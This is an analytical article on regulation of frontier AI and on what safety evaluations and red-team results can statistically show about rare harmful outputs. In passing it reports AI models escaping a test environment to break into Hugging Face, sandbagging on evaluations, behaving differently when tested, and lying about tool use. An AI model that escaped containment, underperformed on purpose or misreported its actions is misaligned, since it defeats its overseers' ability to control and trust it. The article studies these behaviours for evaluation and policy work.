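Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to act on such a disagreement. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers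 from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The Commission still depends heavily on what companies reveal. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

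### The US interventions of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says the disclaimer was necessary because the order invoked no statute that would allow licensing, and a court would quickly have blocked an attempt to impose it without one.

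Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It applied them to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from the market, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. The models returned on July 1.

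*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) describes the main question in those weeks as whether the government had singled Anthropic out. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this process should not "become the long-term default".

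Lawfare's October 2026 article on these events calls the result a licensing system in practice. A license requirement makes an activity illegal without prior permission, and no American law does that for AI models. But a developer that has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market has a strong reason to ask first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument, and its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary program would work as preapproval. OpenAI also limited its release by agreement, so a court would have little to strike down.

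Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) seems right about the pressure on developers. But most licensing systems publish their criteria, set how long a license lasts and allow some kind of appeal, and this one does none of these as far as outsiders can see. According to the paper, the administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August and declined to make it public. Developers therefore can't know what score on which test would count as dangerous, or what evidence would get a restriction lifted.

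Secrecy also makes the June 12 decision hard to judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may have been punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of Claude and were not especially frightened by the model. People could check this if they had a published threshold and a test result. The article supports Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

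### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

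No official decides whether the results are good enough. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it protects good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company can therefore be penalized for hiding a bad result, but probably not for honestly reporting a clean result and turning out to be wrong about the future.

The RAISE Act, New York's equivalent, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The version legislators first passed would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's, replacing this restriction on release with disclosure requirements. Developers can largely reuse their work across these regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*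 (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU's code and also on SB 53.

### Tests without a verdict in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before release, but developers give it access voluntarily and it has no power to block a release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the 2023 government paper that set up the institute under its original name, stated that it is not a regulator. The paper added that the institute's evaluations would not aim to declare any system safe, because the available techniques might not justify that conclusion.

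Under this policy, the institute's evaluations can establish that a model did something worrying in a test, but not that it won't do so elsewhere. When a developer mentions the institute's testing in a system card, it is reporting only that the model was tested, and readers should not treat this as a pass.

### Connecticut's proposal for repeated tests

A regulator can also make permission depend on continued testing. Connecticut has proposed this for the AI that insurers use to set prices and handle claims, as Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. The proposal would also require insurers to have ways to halt unauthorized actions by their AI. US insurance commissioners are separately expanding a pilot program for evaluating insurers' AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

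If a system develops a fault at a random time and the test always finds it, the fault goes undetected for an average of six months with annual tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. If each test has only an independent 50% chance of finding the fault, the averages rise to 18 months and six weeks. Frequent testing can therefore make up for a mediocre test, but only if the test does not miss the same faults every time. Running the same 520 prompts every month would never reveal a fault that none of them triggers.

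### Why US regulators removed credit ratings from their rules

Financial regulators once gave private credit ratings legal force. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognized agencies rated highly. Regulators later used ratings to decide how much capital banks needed and what money market funds could buy. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that agencies were by then selling "regulatory licenses", because a high rating was valuable for its legal privileges even if it gave investors no new information.

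Credit rating agencies had a long and fairly good record of sorting safer corporate bonds from riskier ones. They then applied the same grades to securities built from thousands of mortgages, for which they had no comparable record. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. Many institutions had bought them partly because the rating was sufficient under the rules.

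Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to replace any reliance on credit ratings in its rules with a standard of its own. The agencies did this in two main ways. The first was to make the buyer responsible for judging credit risk. Under the banking regulators' 2012 rules, a bank must determine for itself that a bond's issuer is likely to repay in full and on time. It may consider a rating but can't rely on that alone.

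The second was to use observable facts. For securities built from loans, one formula that banks may use to set capital starts from

K = (1 − W) × K₀ + 0.5 × W

where K₀ is the capital required for the underlying loans, usually 8% of their value, and W is the share of those loans in serious trouble, for example 90 days overdue. If W rises from zero to 10%, K rises from 8% to 12.2%. The required capital then depends on K and on how early the particular security would absorb losses. A rating could stay at triple-A until an agency chose to change it, but this formula responds as borrowers stop paying.

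Both replacements have drawbacks. Small banks have few analysts, and a formula can miss risks that a good analyst would see. The Securities and Exchange Commission took until 2015 to finish removing ratings from its main rule on money market funds. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A does not bind, still use ratings.

AI regulators have mostly not written private certificates into law, so they can still avoid this problem. The closest parallel is the EU's presumption of conformity, which will give legal value to a standard whether or not the standard predicts behavior. AI evaluations also rest on weaker evidence than credit ratings did, because they have nothing like the decades of default data behind corporate bond ratings.

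### Barnett and Thiergart's proposal

A regulator that relies on evaluations could make developers defend their reasoning from test results to conclusions about safety. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, and that outside experts review the justifications.

They concentrate on tests of dangerous abilities. Testers can't ask a model to carry out a real attack on a power grid, so they give it a proxy, an easier or safer task that is supposed to indicate the same ability. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it could not do the real thing. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions in this reasoning:

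- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task can't succeed at the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

The second assumption holds only if a model has to be capable of the proxy task to succeed at the real one. A correlation between the two is not enough, because a model that found another route to the attack could fail the test and still be dangerous.

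Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions when the risk is people misusing the model. Evaluators can study what attackers know and give themselves better access to the model than attackers will have. The assumptions are much harder to justify for a model that acts on its own, because it may find methods that no human has considered, or may deliberately do badly on the test.

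Developers need further assumptions to make claims about future models. A common plan is to watch for precursor abilities, meaning simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when a model shows them. This works only if the precursors come first and the gap is long enough to run a test in between. Barnett and Thiergart say that no one can currently predict the size of that gap or show that it exists.

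The most controversial part of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal is that development should stop if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. They also believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so a strict version of their rule would halt work on the most advanced models now. People who think such a halt would be a disaster will reject the rule, though those who already want one may see this as its main attraction.

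Disclosure does not depend on the halt. With a published list, a regulator could see which claims have evidence behind them, and outside experts could challenge the weakest. A similar list would also have helped buyers of mortgage securities, whose triple-A ratings rested partly on assumptions about house prices that few buyers examined.

### The case for acting on imperfect evidence

The main objection to demanding strong justification is that a regulator has to decide before that justification is available. A regulator that ignores weak evidence leaves the decision to developers, who have the same evidence and more reason to read it favorably.

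Even a poor test can improve decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 40% chance of being dangerous:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

That is four times the original risk and could easily justify a delay. A regulator that waited for a better test would let all of those models through.

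Under the same numbers, a pass is weaker evidence, because a model that passes still has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. That may be acceptable for a writing assistant, but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Barnett and Thiergart accept most of this. They want developers to run evaluations even when the assumptions are unjustified, and object only to using the results to argue that a system is safe.

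Their disagreement with the defenders of imperfect evidence is therefore mainly about models that pass. If most of these models are safe, stopping all of them would do great harm to users as well as developers, but releasing all of them on the basis of a test like this would eventually let a dangerous one through. A regulator can reasonably block a release on weak evidence of danger, because it can reverse the decision within weeks, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models. It needs much better evidence before giving a passing result a legal effect that lasts for years.

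## What a clean result shows about rare failures

To rely on a clean result, such as Qwen-7B-Chat's 520 harmless answers on AdvBench, a reader must first generalize from the sample to all requests of the same kind. Statistically, one clean result can be strong evidence against a common harm and almost no evidence about a rare one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of some kind of request, and testers draw n of those requests at random. If the answers are independent, each one is harmless with probability 1 − p, so

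chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of answering 520 requests without a harmful answer. Kaur (2026) calculates the chance of such a false pass for a range of harm rates and test sizes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
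| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 would show no failures on it about four times out of five, and would produce about 100 harmful answers in a million uses.

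Testers don't know p, so they have to work backwards. The usual method is to find the harm rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known among doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They give it for samples of more than 30 patients.

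For 520 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A clean run on AdvBench is therefore consistent with up to about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million uses, even if every request is exactly the kind tested.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand used the example of a dye for X-ray imaging. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's risk. Even the old dye would have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the new dye's record gave little reason to switch.

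### An upper bound is a poor estimate

An insurer that put the 0.57% into its pricing formula as a precaution would raise the expected loss in the earlier help-desk example from $9,600 a year to about $55,000, although nobody had seen a single harmful answer. Drug regulators have a similar problem when they use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make those side effects look more common than they are.

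Cautious assumptions can also lead to reckless conclusions. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe how Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder on a test that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, and at 5.3% using the researchers' best estimate of that rate. A company that assumes a high false-alarm rate for its AI monitor could dismiss the monitor's first real warning in the same way.

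Winkler and his coauthors recommend combining the clean record with a prior, meaning what people believed about the risk beforehand. For the new dye they chose a very uncertain prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old dye's. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate fell to 0.022%. If the prior had the same average but was as firm as a record of 15 reactions in 10,000 patients, the estimate would have fallen only to 0.148%.

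When an evaluation finds no failures, the estimated failure rate depends mostly on the prior. This complicates AI evaluations because a developer and a regulator may reasonably start from very different priors about a new model. It is still better to argue about the priors openly than to leave each reader of a system card to supply their own.

### Common harms and rare harms

A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move someone's beliefs, whatever they believed before. It compares how probable the result is if the model is unsafe with how probable it is if the model is acceptable:

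odds of unsafe after the test = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

where p₁ is the unsafe model's harm rate and p₀ the acceptable model's. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all. Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The table applies this to 520 prompts, starting from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe.

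| Unsafe rate against acceptable rate | Chance of unsafe after no failures | Chance of unsafe after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 43.5% | 60.7% |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 49.4% | 66.1% |

A clean result is strong evidence that a harm isn't common. A model with a 1% harm rate would average about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none would be surprising, and even a single failure would be mild evidence of a lower rate. A model with a 0.01% harm rate would almost certainly pass, as would one that never causes the harm, so a clean result barely helps distinguish them.

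One observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the unsafe rate is below about 1.33 in 1,000. That threshold is roughly 0.69 divided by the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it drops to about 7 in a million.

These figures depend on comparing a model with one exactly twice as safe, which limits how much a single failure can shift the odds. Suppose instead that an acceptable model fails once in a million answers and an unsafe one fails once in 1,000. One failure in 520 prompts then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by almost 600, while a clean result cuts them by only about 40%. For the worst harms, a regulator mostly wants to know whether the model can produce the output at all. A single failure that testers can reproduce nearly settles this, while a clean benchmark result provides very little evidence about it.

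Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most a benchmark can feasibly include. Even a clean result on that many could not halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. This limit will rise as running models gets cheaper, though writing a million meaningfully different prompts may stay difficult. Another option is a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers, which are more common and so easier to measure. But the evaluation then measures borderline answers, so someone has to show that they correlate with the serious ones.

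### Showing that one model is safer than another

Leaderboards and "twice as safe" announcements compare models, which usually takes far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result on 299 prompts. To distinguish that model from one with a 0.5% rate, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model. That gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists.

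On 520 prompts, the two models would average 5.2 and 2.6 failures, and luck alone often produces a gap of two or three. Kaur finds that a benchmark the size of AdvBench would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time. Large differences take fewer prompts to detect. For example, it doesn't take 3,700 prompts to show that Qwen-7B-Chat was safer on AdvBench than DeepSeek-7B-Chat.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

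All of this assumes that the answers are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The standard correction is

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation for formal reporting. Even so, few developers publish what a reader would need for the rough version.

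In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 test prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This suggests a rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. But a deployer needs the rate per response, because users receive responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models, first taking one answer per request and then 10,000. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B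 after one answer per request, but less safe after 1,000.

Some of that increase could come from errors by the judge, which was itself a language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of safe requests at least once. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate was much lower than this, unless it made more mistakes on the other models' answers. So most of the Llama result is probably real, but testing for failures this rare requires a judge that makes errors less often than the failures occur.

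### When a red team finds nothing

A red team's failure to find anything can be much better evidence than a clean benchmark. How much better depends on two numbers: q₁, the chance that the team gets a harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. If n separate campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In Kaur's illustrative example, a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign by that team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much, if it were distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

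Now suppose that the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Its success rate against unsafe models is the same as before, but five unsuccessful campaigns in a row are now weaker evidence than one was. If both rates are 90%, finding nothing is no evidence that the model is acceptable. Readers therefore need a developer to report its red team's success rates against both unsafe and acceptable models.

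A trial here is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one. A second trial means starting afresh, ideally with a different person.

Developers can estimate q₁ by having the red team test a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the red team's success rate against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If evaluation awareness improves the tested model's behavior but not the reference model's, the calculation will overstate how reassuring the result is.

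### Forecasting failures from near misses

A clean result records only that nothing happened, although some of the refusals may have been close calls. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information. For each test prompt they measure an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model would produce the harmful behavior if someone sent that prompt again. They convert each probability p into a score,

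score = −ln(−ln p)

and plot the ten highest scores against how rare they are, on a logarithmic scale. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that these points often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. On the straight line, −ln p shrinks by a quarter each time prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 100,000 would then have about a 2% chance of producing the harmful behavior, even though no prompt in a test of 1,000 had a chance close to that.

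Jones and his coauthors, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

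These results are encouraging but rough. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large, though mostly among very small probabilities. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts extended at most a thousand times beyond the sample, and they assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts.

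Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that the method needs a straight tail and a sample that includes every kind of prompt that matters. In one of their experiments, optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so the line described only the milder prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

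More careful curve fitting can't fix this, because no forecast from ordinary prompts will work if a model's behavior on them reveals nothing about how it will respond to a rare kind of attack. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But without a safeguard, the training can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one such run, the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

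### Making rare failures common enough to count

Testers can also estimate a rare failure rate by deliberately producing more failures and then correcting for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

If the original model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer and the unsafe version has a 1 in 10 chance, 500 answers from the unsafe version will include about 50 harmful ones. Counting each as one thousandth of a failure gives 0.05 failures in 500, which matches the original model's rate. This technique, called importance sampling, matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

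Estimating a model's rare failures by sampling from an unsafe version of it goes wrong if that version fails in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original's harmful answers, the few that do appear get enormous statistical weights and make the estimate unreliable. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which most buyers and insurers don't have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort to partly written answers that seem to be heading toward the failure.

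An accurate estimate for one prompt may be little help in predicting the result for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. They also report that estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But the split was random, so both parts probably contained versions of nearly every request, which made this easier than predicting results for a new kind of request.

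Failures often cluster, and finding a cluster can help testers estimate how often a model fails. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models many versions of simple math problems. In one problem, about 82% of a model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By testing inputs like these more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate failure rates. They found that two models, both more than 99.9% accurate, differed by a factor of 2.4 in how often they failed. But testers have to see some failures before they can learn where to look, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare. Dangerous requests, unlike these math problems, also have no neat list of values to search.

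For still rarer failures, the methods give different estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion in very small models. Some methods never found an input that caused the event, so they estimated its probability as zero, which is the same problem as with the original clean result. Others overestimated the probability. Which method scored best depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it, so a regulator and a developer could sensibly choose different ones.

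The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's answers, while most of these methods need access to its internals or probabilities. The researchers find the most extreme responses in a first batch, generate prompts similar to the ones that caused them, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach a 1 in 1,000 event. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts come from a random procedure that strings together pieces of another model's vocabulary. The researchers say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behavior will occur in real use.

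## How closely evaluations have matched behavior after release

A clean result limits harm in real use only if something ties the test's inputs to the real ones.

Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the share of each kind of input in the test. As before, the w's are the shares in real use and the h's are the model's harm rates on each kind. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, then

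harm rate in use = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … ≤ k × (t₁h₁ + t₂h₂ + …) = k × harm rate in the test

If a model fails up to 10 times as often in use as in testing (k = 10), the upper bound of 0.57% from 520 clean answers becomes 5.7%. AdvBench contains no refund questions, so no value of k can turn the clean result into a limit on how often a help desk model will fail when customers ask about refunds.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyzes a bad case for evaluations, in which a model behaves differently whenever an input has some feature that is rare in the test but common in use. Suppose a model misbehaves only in conversations longer than 50 messages, which make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs but 5% of real ones. It would pass a 520-prompt test about 95% of the time and then misbehave in 5% of real conversations. The paper mostly concerns models that recognize tests, but a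 model without that ability could fail in the same way.

One remedy is to weight the benchmark failure rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is in real use, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends. A 1% failure rate matters far more for a common kind of request than for a very rare one.

Benchmark developers usually don't know these shares, though the companies that run the models have the information in their logs. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks and found little clarity about how to make the results apply to real use.

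### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids estimating the w's by taking its inputs straight from real conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested it on four releases of the company's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
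2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior and count how many replies the grader flags. This gives the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If the grader flags K of N replies, the forecast is (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1), so zero flags in 100,000 replies gives a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000.

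The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment, and most of the others involve dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release, and replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The researchers therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but they did not make all of them before release.

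### Simulation against difficult prompts

OpenAI's system cards have usually reported how a model handles a set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these scores and the simulations predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulations got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulations were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the 92% figure in its key points without mentioning that it excluded the smaller changes.

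Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts involved extremist content. All four models had clean results in this category, so the results predicted no change from one model to the next. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6.

GPT-5.4 also had a clean result on difficult prompts about nonviolent crime. The researchers forecast real rates from such scores by fitting a line for each category to earlier models' scores and real rates. For nonviolent crime, this method gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, while simulation gave 12.0. The real rate was 11.4, about 16 times the first forecast, so it would have been a mistake to take the clean result as a sign that the problem was almost gone.

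The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the difficult prompts, because each line was based on only three earlier models and OpenAI designed the prompts to be hard rather than typical. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, over 300 times its rate in real use. The difficult prompts may still be better than simulation for finding out how a model behaves under pressure.

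### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts for three releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

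The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
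| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The habit is fairly harmless, but an insurer that made the same mistake about a behavior that leads to claims could lose a lot of money.

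To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to real conversations it had already had with users. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Without that source of error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers attribute the simulation error mainly to differences between their software and what ChatGPT users get, which they have since fixed.

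Changes in what users asked for caused less trouble. But these releases were only months apart and were used in the same product, so the finding may not hold for a model with major new abilities that people use in new ways.

Rates also changed while a model was in use. The rate of a typical behavior varied more within one release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI sometimes updates the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives a model, which may explain part of this variation. Even an exact measurement of a model's behavior in its first month of use would therefore predict its behavior in the second month imperfectly.

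### The previous model's record as a forecast

Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with a forecast that takes almost no work, which is that each behavior will be as common in the new model as in the previous one. They had predicted that simulation would win. They scored each forecast by

loss = −[K × ln f + (N − K) × ln(1 − f)] ÷ N

where f is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies flagged among the N they checked after release. The loss is lowest when f equals the observed rate. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the result did not support their prediction (the p-value was 0.66).

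The two forecasts are just as close on the other measures. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation on a logarithmic scale is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. Some behaviors are always far more common than others, so a forecast can have a high correlation without any information about what is new in a model.

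The average loss depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts, without which simulation would have come out ahead. Simulation had been ahead, though not significantly, until the researchers discovered that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They also found an error in the rates they had estimated from the difficult prompts. After correction, simulation still beat those estimates (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. The original forecasts from March 6 did not significantly beat either rival.

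A record of real use can be a good predictor, even for a different model, if the developer and the users are the same. Rates of misbehavior persisted better than most fund returns do, but they are also easier to predict. Predicting them is closer to predicting that stock funds will again be more volatile than bond funds, which is easier than predicting which stock fund will do best.

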